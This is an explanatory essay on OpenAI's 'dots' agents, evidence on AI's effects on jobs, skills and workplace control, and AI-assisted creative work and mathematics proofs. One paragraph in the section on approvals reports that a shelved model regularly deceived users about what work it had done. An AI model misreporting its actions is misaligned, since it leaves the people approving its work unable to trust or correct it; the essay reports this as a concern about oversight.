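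CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Altman told the audience they could delegate work to a dot as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff". 凤凰网's detailed account of the keynote, *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), says he spoke of handing over a whole responsibility. One of his examples was starting next year's budget process and keeping every team on schedule. Another was watching for new bug reports, then testing and fixing each bug and drafting the change for review.

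Handing over a responsibility gives away more of a job than handing over a task. In the bookkeeping example, AI takes either the simple part of the job or the expert part, and the bookkeeper does the rest. Someone responsible for the accounts also notices that a supplier has charged twice, and decides whether to call him today or wait. If a dot does that too, the bookkeeper has very little left to do except approve the result.

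OpenAI also announced specialist dots, which a company sets up for a particular role. 凤凰网 lists accounting, marketing and law as examples. An ordinary dot belongs to its user, and OpenAI calls it "an extension of you", according to *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), an essay on another AI software firm's blog. But an accounting dot is named after an occupation, and the company that employs the accountants sets it up.

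Most of the other launches were also for office work. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, thinks OpenAI wants ChatGPT to become an operating system for work, with documents, slides and agents in one place. ChatGPT Space is a shared workspace where colleagues and their dots can edit the same pages. A meetings plugin takes notes and lists each person's next steps. Codex Security Cloud scans a company's code for weaknesses and prepares fixes for someone to review. These tools mostly leave a person in charge of the task, so they are closer to augmentation than dots are, though the meetings plugin automates note-taking.

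The new Pro 500 plan costs $500 a month and gives the highest usage allowance and access to a much faster version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. At the average bookkeeper's wage in 2018, $500 would pay one person for about 27 hours of work. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the cheaper Pro plans also included a dot. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the Plus plan (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*), which cost $20 a month when Forlini wrote. In the task model, such prices make the productivity effect large and also give employers a strong reason to automate.

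### Time returned or jobs automated

OpenAI argues that dots give people back their time and attention. In the film it showed at DevDay, a dot finds a new supplier after a wedding cake falls through, and gets a child a place in an after-school class. One user says that her dot goes through whatever came in overnight and tells her only about what is urgent, so she feels less tied to her phone. The Japanese version of the launch page, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that people can attempt ambitious projects they never had the time or help for.

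This case is strong where nobody was being paid to do the work. Reynar repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot detected the omission, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved it. No bookkeeper lost pay, and the tester presumably received his. A parent who no longer has to refresh a booking page at seven in the morning also keeps the time she saves.

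*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes a slightly more complicated case, a test by the technology journalist Casey Newton. His dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered questions from his bookkeeper. For Newton, these were simple side tasks in an expert job, so he should gain from losing them, as the accounting clerks did. The bookkeeper still had her job, but if Newton later lets the dot do the accounts too, she will lose a client to the same product that saved him time.

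OpenAI puts more weight on replacing labour when it markets to companies. It says teams can use Frontier, its platform for running agents inside firms, to "hire AI coworkers" that take on many of the tasks people already do on a computer. At DevDay, Altman described how dots could move an app off old software that was about to shut down, a job that involves searching all the code for anything that might break. According to 凤凰网, he asked the audience to think about how many people this would have taken the old way, how long they would have needed, and what else they could have been doing.

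Altman meant the last part as a benefit, and it is one for a company with more good ideas than engineers. But an employer could answer that the engineers could have been working somewhere else. His answer will depend partly on how much more software his customers want when it gets cheaper (the e in the bookkeeping example) and on whether his engineers can do something the dots can't.

OpenAI responds to worries about control by saying that people approve the important steps. Forlini reports that a dot has to ask before it changes a password, permanently deletes data or installs software, and that users can add their own rules. When a dot looks for ways to help in the background, it can read the connected apps but not send messages or change anything. In the film, users also direct the work. One tells her dot to put the findings about customers' experience ahead of the growth figures in a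 board presentation, and another reserves the decision to release a new version of an app.

The standard list of approvals protects users from accidents more than it protects their role. A bookkeeper whose dot never deletes a file without asking may still have nothing to do but agree with it. Whether she is a chief with a good assistant or a reverse centaur depends on how many decisions she gets an hour and whether she knows enough to refuse one. Autor and Thompson's result suggests that if approving the work takes expertise, a few people will do it and earn well. Almost anyone could do it if her employer treats it as a formality, and the job would then pay very little.

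Meaningful approval also requires accurate information about what the dot did. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, according to the same report that describes Newton's test. Dots run on its predecessor, which OpenAI considers much better behaved, but a user who approves work from a summary still has to trust that the summary is accurate. Checking the work itself uses up some of the time the dot saved, and a user would have more to check with a team of dots, which OpenAI plans to offer.

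The case for dots is convincing for people who work for themselves, because they choose the rules and keep the time they save. Employees have less control. OpenAI first offered dots to large companies as a trial that was off by default, but since 2 December it has switched them on by default for its Enterprise customers. An accountant at one of these companies may well get a dot she likes, but her employer decides whether to set up a separate accounting dot and what to do with the hours either dot saves.

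## What AI has changed so far in jobs, skills and control at work

OpenAI launched dots at the end of September 2026, so nobody has had time to measure how they affect an accountant's job. The evidence so far covers earlier, weaker tools, mostly chatbots. It starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of the employment figures stop in mid-2026 or earlier. This evidence can show whether AI had begun to change jobs, skills and control over work by then, but not what will happen once agents take over whole responsibilities.

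### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in November 2026 than it would have had if pre-pandemic growth had continued, according to the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 trend to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual number of about 31.9 million.

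White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which accounts for nearly half of the gap. The remainder is growth that did not happen. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so this was not a general slump.

Employment can fall like this without mass layoffs, because people retire or change careers every month and a firm that stops replacing them shrinks. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". This loss is easy to overlook, since a graduate who never got an office job is not counted in layoffs.

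The trend line from 2005 to 2019 cannot separate the effect of AI from other possible causes of the gap. Firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and higher interest rates made it expensive to expand. The researchers say that both may have contributed. A narrower figure in the report points more directly to AI. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. The drop is small, but it appears where one would expect it if AI were doing the work that firms used to give to beginners.

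### Young workers in exposed jobs

Finding out whether AI is responsible means comparing jobs it can do with jobs it can't. Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote *The Turing Trap*, and two Stanford colleagues did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, while construction is not.

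Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while it rose by 10 per cent in the other three groups. The researchers say that young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups. A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent.

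In the two most exposed groups of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent. Workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the totals. The researchers find no sign of job losses across the economy.

As in the Burning Glass report, the change came through hiring. Young people in jobs exposed to AI did not leave or lose them any faster than before, but firms hired fewer new ones. (Another study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite did find signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.) So far AI seems to have made it harder to enter a trade without hurting the people already in one, which is nearly the reverse of what happened to the handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed after they had learned their trade.

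Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but found no similar fall where people mostly use it for help. They relied on Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts conversations with its chatbot, Claude, by occupation and by whether Claude does a task for the user or helps the user do it. A fairly large increase in automation (one standard deviation) went with a fall of about 10 per cent in young people's employment. Among workers over 40, more use of AI for help went with slightly higher employment. This is some of the best evidence for Altman's view that the kind of AI we get matters more than the amount.

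The researchers found little difference in pay between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs. But they could see only base salaries, and many of the most exposed workers earn a good deal in bonuses and shares. AI may also have taken simple tasks from some jobs and expert tasks from others, so that rises and falls in pay cancel out, as Autor and Thompson's model allows. Or employers may be slow to change salaries.

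### How much of this is AI?

Rising interest rates, rather than AI, could explain the fall in entry-level hiring. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accepted that interest rates affect overall employment but argued that they poorly explain why entry-level hiring fell especially sharply.

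Their August figures support them. The gap in young people's employment growth between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed is 17.9 percentage points, or 17.8 after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The occupations that high rates hurt most, such as construction, tend to be ones that AI can't do. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall. But the sensitivity measure is based on the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected software firms and consultancies.

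Education is a more serious problem. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to about 9 points, which is only just distinguishable from chance. Perhaps something else harmed young graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, and the harm is being wrongly attributed to AI. Or perhaps AI is best at what people learn from books and lectures. In that case, education is the reason these workers are exposed, and allowing for it removes part of the effect being measured. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because none of the least exposed occupations employs many graduates.

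Exposed occupations had also followed an unusual path before ChatGPT, booming during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, and then falling back. Since the peak in mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs has dropped by about 30 points relative to the least exposed. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022. The end of the boom doesn't explain the other 17, which took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019.

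The effect also looks much smaller in national statistics. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for the youngest workers was about 13 points at ADP's clients but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. ADP's clients are larger than most firms and employ more people in occupations exposed to AI.

The choice of firms probably also explains an apparent conflict with the Burning Glass report. Employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 4 per cent at ADP's clients, while white-collar employment fell nationally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed only firms that stayed in the records throughout, which excluded those that closed, so their sample grew faster than the economy did.

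Large American firms seem to have cut back on hiring beginners for jobs exposed to AI. It is still unclear how far this is true of the whole country and how much of it AI caused. The researchers describe their results as early indicators, not proof of cause.

### Denmark

Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, not whether anyone there uses it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark about their use of AI. The workers were in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. The study linked their answers to monthly government records of pay and hours, then compared how earnings had changed for people who took up chatbots and for similar people who did not.

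By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, the average effect of chatbots on pay and hours in eleven Danish occupations was close to zero. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent in either direction. The same was true of people who used a chatbot every day and of people who said it made them much more productive. None of the eleven occupations was an exception. Rigid rules do not explain the result, because Danish employers can hire and fire almost as easily as American ones and most of these workers negotiate their pay every year.

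Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment fell in occupations exposed to AI, as it did in the United States. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not. If chatbots were replacing beginners, one would expect that to happen first at the workplaces that encouraged their use. The lack of a difference is the strongest evidence that something other than AI caused the fall.

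However, about 40 per cent of workers had used a chatbot on the job even at workplaces that offered no encouragement, training or company chatbot, so the study compares more use with less use rather than with no use. It could also miss effects that reach every firm at once. An accounting firm that has never bought an AI tool may still put off hiring trainees because it expects software to do their work next year, or because a competitor with AI has taken some of its clients. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make a similar point about studies that compare firms with and without AI.

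The date also matters, because at the end of 2024 most people used AI by typing questions into a chat window, and few had agents that could carry out a long piece of work. But timing can't explain everything, since the gap at ADP's clients was already large by then. The two research teams agree that young people's employment in exposed jobs fell, but disagree about the cause.

One Danish finding is encouraging for Altman. People who took up chatbots were more likely than others to change occupation, especially to IT support and office work, which do not require formal qualifications. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. The Burning Glass Institute's report on missing jobs likewise describes AI as "opening new routes between jobs for those who can reach them". A chatbot that explains how to fix a network could well help a shop assistant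 get a job fixing networks. But people who try new tools early may also be more likely to look for better jobs, and the movers were too few to raise chatbot users' average pay.

### Productivity

If AI made people much more capable, a country's workers should produce more per hour. So far the effect on the American economy has come mostly from building AI rather than using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres, and the rise in share prices that came with it, had raised output by about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, left out any gain from people working better with AI because the signs of it are "debatable and not large".

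These jobs in construction and in the shops where shareholders spend their gains may be hiding some of the harm elsewhere, and they depend on spending that could stop.

In July, Furman told a Chinese financial news site that output per hour had grown by 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019, and that AI might have added about half a percentage point over the whole period (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Total growth at that rate is about 14 per cent, so AI would account for roughly one-thirtieth of it. He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, not to the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

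Other economists disagree about whether any productivity gain is visible. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told the same reporter that the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from using workers and equipment more efficiently, and that 2026 was worse by this measure. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first found no trace of AI in the national figures, but he changed his mind in March 2026 when officials revised them sharply upwards. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) think that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI had spread. They all agree that the effect up to mid-2026 was small, whether positive or negative.

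Overall productivity gains can be small even when a few firms or industries gain a lot. Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have put many people to work on AI without producing more yet, so their productivity has fallen. Most have hardly started. Perhaps a tenth have learned how to use it and gained a lot. If he is right, productivity will rise as the others catch up, even if the models stop improving. Steam power was also slow to show up in British output, although the spinning mills had changed radically.

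Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at American firms and found that the gains from AI came mainly from new products and more demand, not from cutting costs. This is much closer to Altman's Renaissance than to the Industrial Revolution, when factory owners replaced weavers with children. But the executives perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure, so they may also have been too positive about where the gains came from.

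The evidence up to mid-2026 does not support the fear that AI is already putting large numbers of people out of work, and it includes some examples of workers who moved up, as Altman hopes. The evidence that AI creates opportunities for everyone is much weaker. Most 23-year-olds need somebody to hire them, unlike the founders Altman likes to describe, who can start a company with an idea and a chatbot.

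### Detection rates without the AI

Medicine offers an unusually clear test of whether people keep their unaided skill after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths that could turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. If researchers switch the software off after some months, they can check whether the doctor still finds as many growths as before.

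*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done in the three months after. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. If the two groups of patients were similar, the doctors missed growths in about six of every hundred later patients that they would have found a few months earlier.

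The result got a lot of attention. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) discussed it for American specialists under the subtitle "Could It Be Making Us Worse?" But the study did not randomly assign who would have AI or when, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone had made the doctors worse (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

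A Norwegian trial from June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Examinations with a growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
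|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found clearly more with the software. When they lost it, they seemed to keep part of the gain, but the patients in that last phase were older and more of them had symptoms. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found that these doctors were about as good without the software as they had been before using it.

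AI made no reliable difference for the experienced doctors at any stage. This may explain why they showed no loss afterward, since doctors who get little from a tool have less reason to rely on it. The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a modest loss or prove that the Polish doctors' loss was a fluke, because the two teams counted different kinds of growth and the Norwegian study had only 13 doctors. Three of its seven less experienced doctors did only 56 examinations between them after the software was removed.

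AI may also help doctors learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work. A commentary on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called its findings "a reassuring signal". Together, these studies suggest that AI's effect on a doctor's skill depends on whether she keeps looking for herself while using the software. They do not show that AI generally erodes skill.

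### Learning with an answer machine

The software in these trials only marks spots on the screen. The doctor still has to steer the camera, look at each spot and decide what it is. But a chatbot can do the whole exercise, which makes it easier to produce good work without learning anything.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how chatbots affect learning in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. Both chatbots helped greatly during practice. But in a later exam without any help, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had used only books and notes, while pupils who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as them. The experiment shows that two tools built on the same AI can have quite different effects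 on what people remember. The pupils used an older model for only a few lessons, though, so we can't tell from these results what a year with a good tutor would do.

Anthropic found something similar with adults. In a trial it published early in 2026, programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant were not reliably faster, and they did worse on a quiz about the library later that day. Among them, those who had asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had only asked for code. The trial was small, and a same-day quiz is a poor guide to what someone will know in six months, but Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result unfavourable to its own business.

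In Altman's terms, the pupils with the ordinary chatbot were more capable only while they had it. The tutoring version was designed to make pupils do some of the work themselves, as Thomas Platter had to when he learned Hebrew from a printed grammar. An employer who needs code by Friday has no reason to make programmers work that way.

### Who will train the next experts?

People also learn by doing junior work, so the fall in entry-level hiring threatens skills as well as jobs. Furman set off an argument about this in October 2026 when he said he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 staff who had doctorates or were working towards them, if he still ran the Council of Economic Advisers and had to pick one. Many friends and former colleagues objected.

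Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, stood by the claim and strengthened it. He thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of thirty-five did when he led it. But he considers whether AI *should* replace them a separate and more important question, because the young economists learned their profession by doing that work. His estimate is a judgement about one unusual office, not a measurement, but he knows the work and had good reason to prefer the opposite conclusion.

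Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer some support. They distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from a textbook, from tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that depend on tacit knowledge. Only the finding about experienced workers holds after controlling for education, so the slower entry-level growth may be another sign of trouble for graduates in general.

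If the pattern is real, firms are paying for judgement that people gained in jobs those firms no longer offer. Each firm can hope to hire its future experts from other firms.

### Who keeps the time that AI saves?

Pay and employment are poor measures of how much control people have over their work. Mihov pointed out that hospitals want more radiologists now that AI helps them get through more scans. That demand eases fears about radiologists' jobs, but it doesn't address Cory Doctorow's worry about whether radiologists decide how long to look at each scan.

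In the Danish survey, 85 per cent of workers who used chatbots said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. Some of these tasks may have been more interesting, and workers also reported gains in creativity and job satisfaction. But little of the saved time seems to have become time off, whereas a translator with her own clients could take a free afternoon.

Chatbots also created new tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 8 per cent of users had taken on new work because of AI at workplaces with no AI policy, compared with about 17 per cent where the employer promoted it. Some used the chatbot to draft and develop ideas, while others checked its output or fitted it into office routines. Even some people who had never used a chatbot got new tasks because of the technology. In the task model, new tasks are good for workers as a group. For an individual worker, it also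 matters whether she asked to check the chatbot's output or was given that task on top of her existing work.

Employers influence how people use AI. Where the company encouraged chatbots, supplied its own and trained people to use it, 93 per cent of workers had tried one at work and 28 per cent used one every day, compared with 7 per cent daily use at workplaces that did none of this. Workers whose employers encouraged chatbots also reported greater benefits. The survey does not show whether they felt free to refuse them.

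Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent months studying an American technology company that offered its staff AI tools but did not make anyone use them. Employees worked faster, took on tasks that colleagues used to do, and worked during lunch breaks and in the evenings, often without being asked. Many found this exciting at first. Later they noticed how much more they were doing, and some felt worn out.

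This was one company in an industry unusually keen on AI, and there was no similar company without AI for comparison. But its experience complicates the picture of the worker as a cog, because its employees chose each extra task themselves, with no manager timing them with a stopwatch as Frederick Taylor's would have. When colleagues can all do more, doing the old amount starts to look like slacking, and these employees ended up with less control over their days than they had wanted.

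Anthropic's Economic Index covers a huge number of real conversations and separates automation from augmentation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used four releases of it, the latest from April 2026. In the later releases, young people's employment was again lower where automation was common, while the results for augmentation were mixed. The Index can't settle who has control at work, because its labels describe how a task is divided between a person and Claude but not who decided on the division.

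The index separates automation from augmentation, but this doesn't show whether AI has given workers more control over their work. A freelance designer who hands her tax return to Claude so that she can spend the morning drawing has gained control, yet the index would class this as automation. It would class a call-centre worker's use of Claude as augmentation, though she might have to improve every reply with its help, eighty times a day, to meet a target set by her manager. The manager and the target never appear in the conversation, so the index can't take them into account. It also doesn't show what happened to the time the designer saved, and it covers only people who use one company's product.

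A worker's control also depends on whether she can afford to refuse. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argued in a November essay that governments should aim for full employment and not rely on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. "Tighter job markets give workers options," he wrote, as quoted by Irwin and Brown. He wants to use revenue from AI's gains to create jobs in care, education and public services.

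The payroll records suggest that those options have been shrinking. Since 2022, American firms have hired less and workers have left their jobs less often, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that are not. In such a market, someone in her first office job may be safe from dismissal but still have little bargaining power. If her employer doubles the number of drafts she has to approve each day, she can complain, but she knows that few other firms are hiring people like her. Altman's hope that AI will give people more say over their lives depends on workers having bargaining power, which better chatbots do not give them.

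## What AI has changed so far in creative work and research

Altman's comparison should work best in art and science. He gave an "explosion in creativity" as his reason for preferring the Renaissance, and the example of discovery he gave at the UN was a mathematical proof. AI has clearly added to the world's stock of pictures, songs, papers and proofs, but it is less clear whether people are creating and discovering more or AI is doing it for them.

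### Better stories, more alike

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which nearly 300 people wrote very short stories. Some wrote without help, while others could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for one story idea or up to five. Readers who did not know which stories had used AI found the assisted ones better written and more enjoyable. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, while those who had scored high gained almost nothing. But the stories that drew on AI ideas were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

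No writer in the experiment could have noticed this loss. Each writer saw her own story improve, but only someone who read all the stories would see how much the plots had in common.

In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reported a similar loss of variety after reanalyzing earlier brainstorming experiments. In one of these, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Working separately, several of those who used ChatGPT came up with the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

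In 2025, Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman repeated the story experiment, but took the plot ideas from ten AI personas with different invented backgrounds. The resulting stories were as varied as those people wrote without AI. So the sameness seems to come from everybody asking one model in much the same way, and a designer can avoid it. But individual writers have little reason to go to this trouble, since their own stories get better either way. A company that sells subscriptions to individuals may also have little reason to promote variety across all writers.

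People may also lose their creative gains when they stop using AI. Qinghan Liu and colleagues had students do creative tasks over several days, some with ChatGPT, and tested them again after taking it away. The students who had used ChatGPT lost their advantage, but their ideas remained more alike. The study was small, but it suggests that ChatGPT improved the students' work while they used it without making them more creative on their own.

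Studies of real workplaces and art sites have found more mixed results. In a field experiment published in 2025, Shuhua Sun and colleagues gave ChatGPT to randomly chosen employees of a Chinese consulting firm. Supervisors rated these employees as more creative only if they habitually planned and checked their own thinking. Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee had earlier studied artists on a large picture-sharing site. Those who took up image generators posted more work and got more approval for it. The subjects of their pictures became less original on average, but the most original subjects became more original.

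### What illustrators, writers and musicians earn

Many people who sell creative work say AI has hurt them financially. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, many illustrators and translators said they had already lost work to AI. In a 2025 University of Cambridge survey, many British novelists said their income had fallen. Both surveys relied on people's own explanations for their losses, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer.

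Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou avoided this problem by using records from an online freelance marketplace. After ChatGPT appeared, freelance writers and editors got fewer jobs and earned less than freelancers whose work it could not do. The same happened to designers after image generators came out. A record of excellent work did not protect freelancers from these losses. Clients on such a site mostly want small jobs done quickly, so the result may not apply to a novelist with a publisher or an illustrator whom art directors ask for by name.

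There is less evidence about musicians. The figure campaigners quote most often, a loss of nearly a quarter of musicians' income, is a forecast for 2028, not a measurement of losses so far. It comes from a 2024 study for CISAC, a worldwide federation of authors' societies.

Some artists say AI lets them make work they couldn't make before. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, used the music generator Suno to turn her poems into songs, which she released in 2025 under the name Xania Monet. The songs got onto American radio charts and won her a recording contract. Jones resembles the founders Altman likes to describe, who have an idea but not the technical skill. She wrote the words, and the software replaced the singer and the band, which other singers complained about.

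The same tool that lets a poet make a record lets an advertising agency make a jingle without hiring anyone. More people can now create something that strangers enjoy, but it is getting harder to make a living that way. The first change looks like what Altman wants, but an illustrator affected by the second might find the handloom weavers a closer comparison.

### More papers on fewer topics

Scientists' use of AI shows the same gap between individual gains and the effect on science as a whole. Hao and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million natural science papers in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, then compared the careers of scientists who used AI with those of scientists who did not.

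Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, the study used software to place papers on a map, with papers on similar subjects close together, and compared how much of the map each group covered. Papers that used AI covered about 4.6 per cent less than the others. Scientists who built on them also engaged with one another 22 per cent less.

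Scientists who adopt a new method early are likely to be ambitious already and to work in well-funded laboratories with many assistants, so the tripling does not mean that AI triples anyone's output. The narrowing is harder to explain this way, since well-funded scientists might be expected to explore more widely. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws scientists to the subjects with the most data, where it works best, so they automate established fields more often than they open new ones.

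Most of the evidence predates chatbots, when using AI in science usually meant training a program to find patterns in measurements. A narrowing of under 5 per cent is also modest. If AI lets a field publish far more, the field may study more topics even while concentrating on a few.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research that used AI tended to combine existing ideas in newer ways, study newer subjects and attract more citations. Scientists who adapted AI to the problems of their own field introduced especially new subjects, which suggests that the benefit depends on whether scientists adapt the tool or just apply it. The study could not measure the use of chatbots for drafting or discussion, which leaves no reliable trace in published papers.

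The two results are compatible because individual papers can become more original while the papers as a group cover a narrower range, just as the AI-assisted stories were individually better but less varied as a collection.

### Who proved the theorems

Mathematics changed more dramatically in 2026 than any other science. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's eighty-year-old conjecture about distances between points. On 6 October, OpenAI released 706 results at once, which mathematicians came to call "The Drop". By early December, AI had settled several of the most famous questions in mathematics. People contributed a good deal to some of these results and very little to others.

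Altman's example was already disputed when he gave it. OpenAI announced on 8 September that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations can break down. The night before, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had released a related result about the equations for fluids without friction. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumours about where the proof had come from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution in November. People were already working on the problem with considerable success when the model solved it, whoever deserves the credit.

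Alpöge also contributed more than any other person to the most important of the new proofs. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, which implies that the number of primes (numbers such as 7 and 11, divisible only by themselves and 1) up to any given point stays close to a known estimate. In August, Anthropic reported that a member of its staff had asked Claude to attempt the problem. Claude failed, but it drew on decades of work by mathematicians to make progress on a weaker question. They had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant points (the zeros of a certain function) lie where all of them would if the hypothesis were true, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 per cent.

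On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole Riemann hypothesis. *Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had secretly planned since his student days to work on it decades later, and had tried to learn every tool it might need. He noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. After that, according to his statement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", combining methods in ways he had not foreseen.

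Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, which might incline him to praise it. But his account is probably fair, because a mathematician gives up a great deal by handing over the credit for this theorem. Claude failed in August and succeeded in November with Alpöge's help, which may have made the difference. But Claude also had new material to work with, since Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins with a result from OpenAI's October release. Alpöge needed under six weeks to build on a rival company's discovery. Historians credit printing with this kind of recombination, though printing could not have made it happen so quickly.

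Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, about four hours apart. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in 1979. The conjecture is that some algebraic expressions that are easy to define take an impractical number of additions and multiplications to compute. It is the algebraic version of P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in computer science, which is whether some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check.

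An internal version of Claude discovered Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of computer-checkable code. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, adds that OpenAI's proof shared some ideas with Anthropic's but differed at important steps. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge thought the work went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques.

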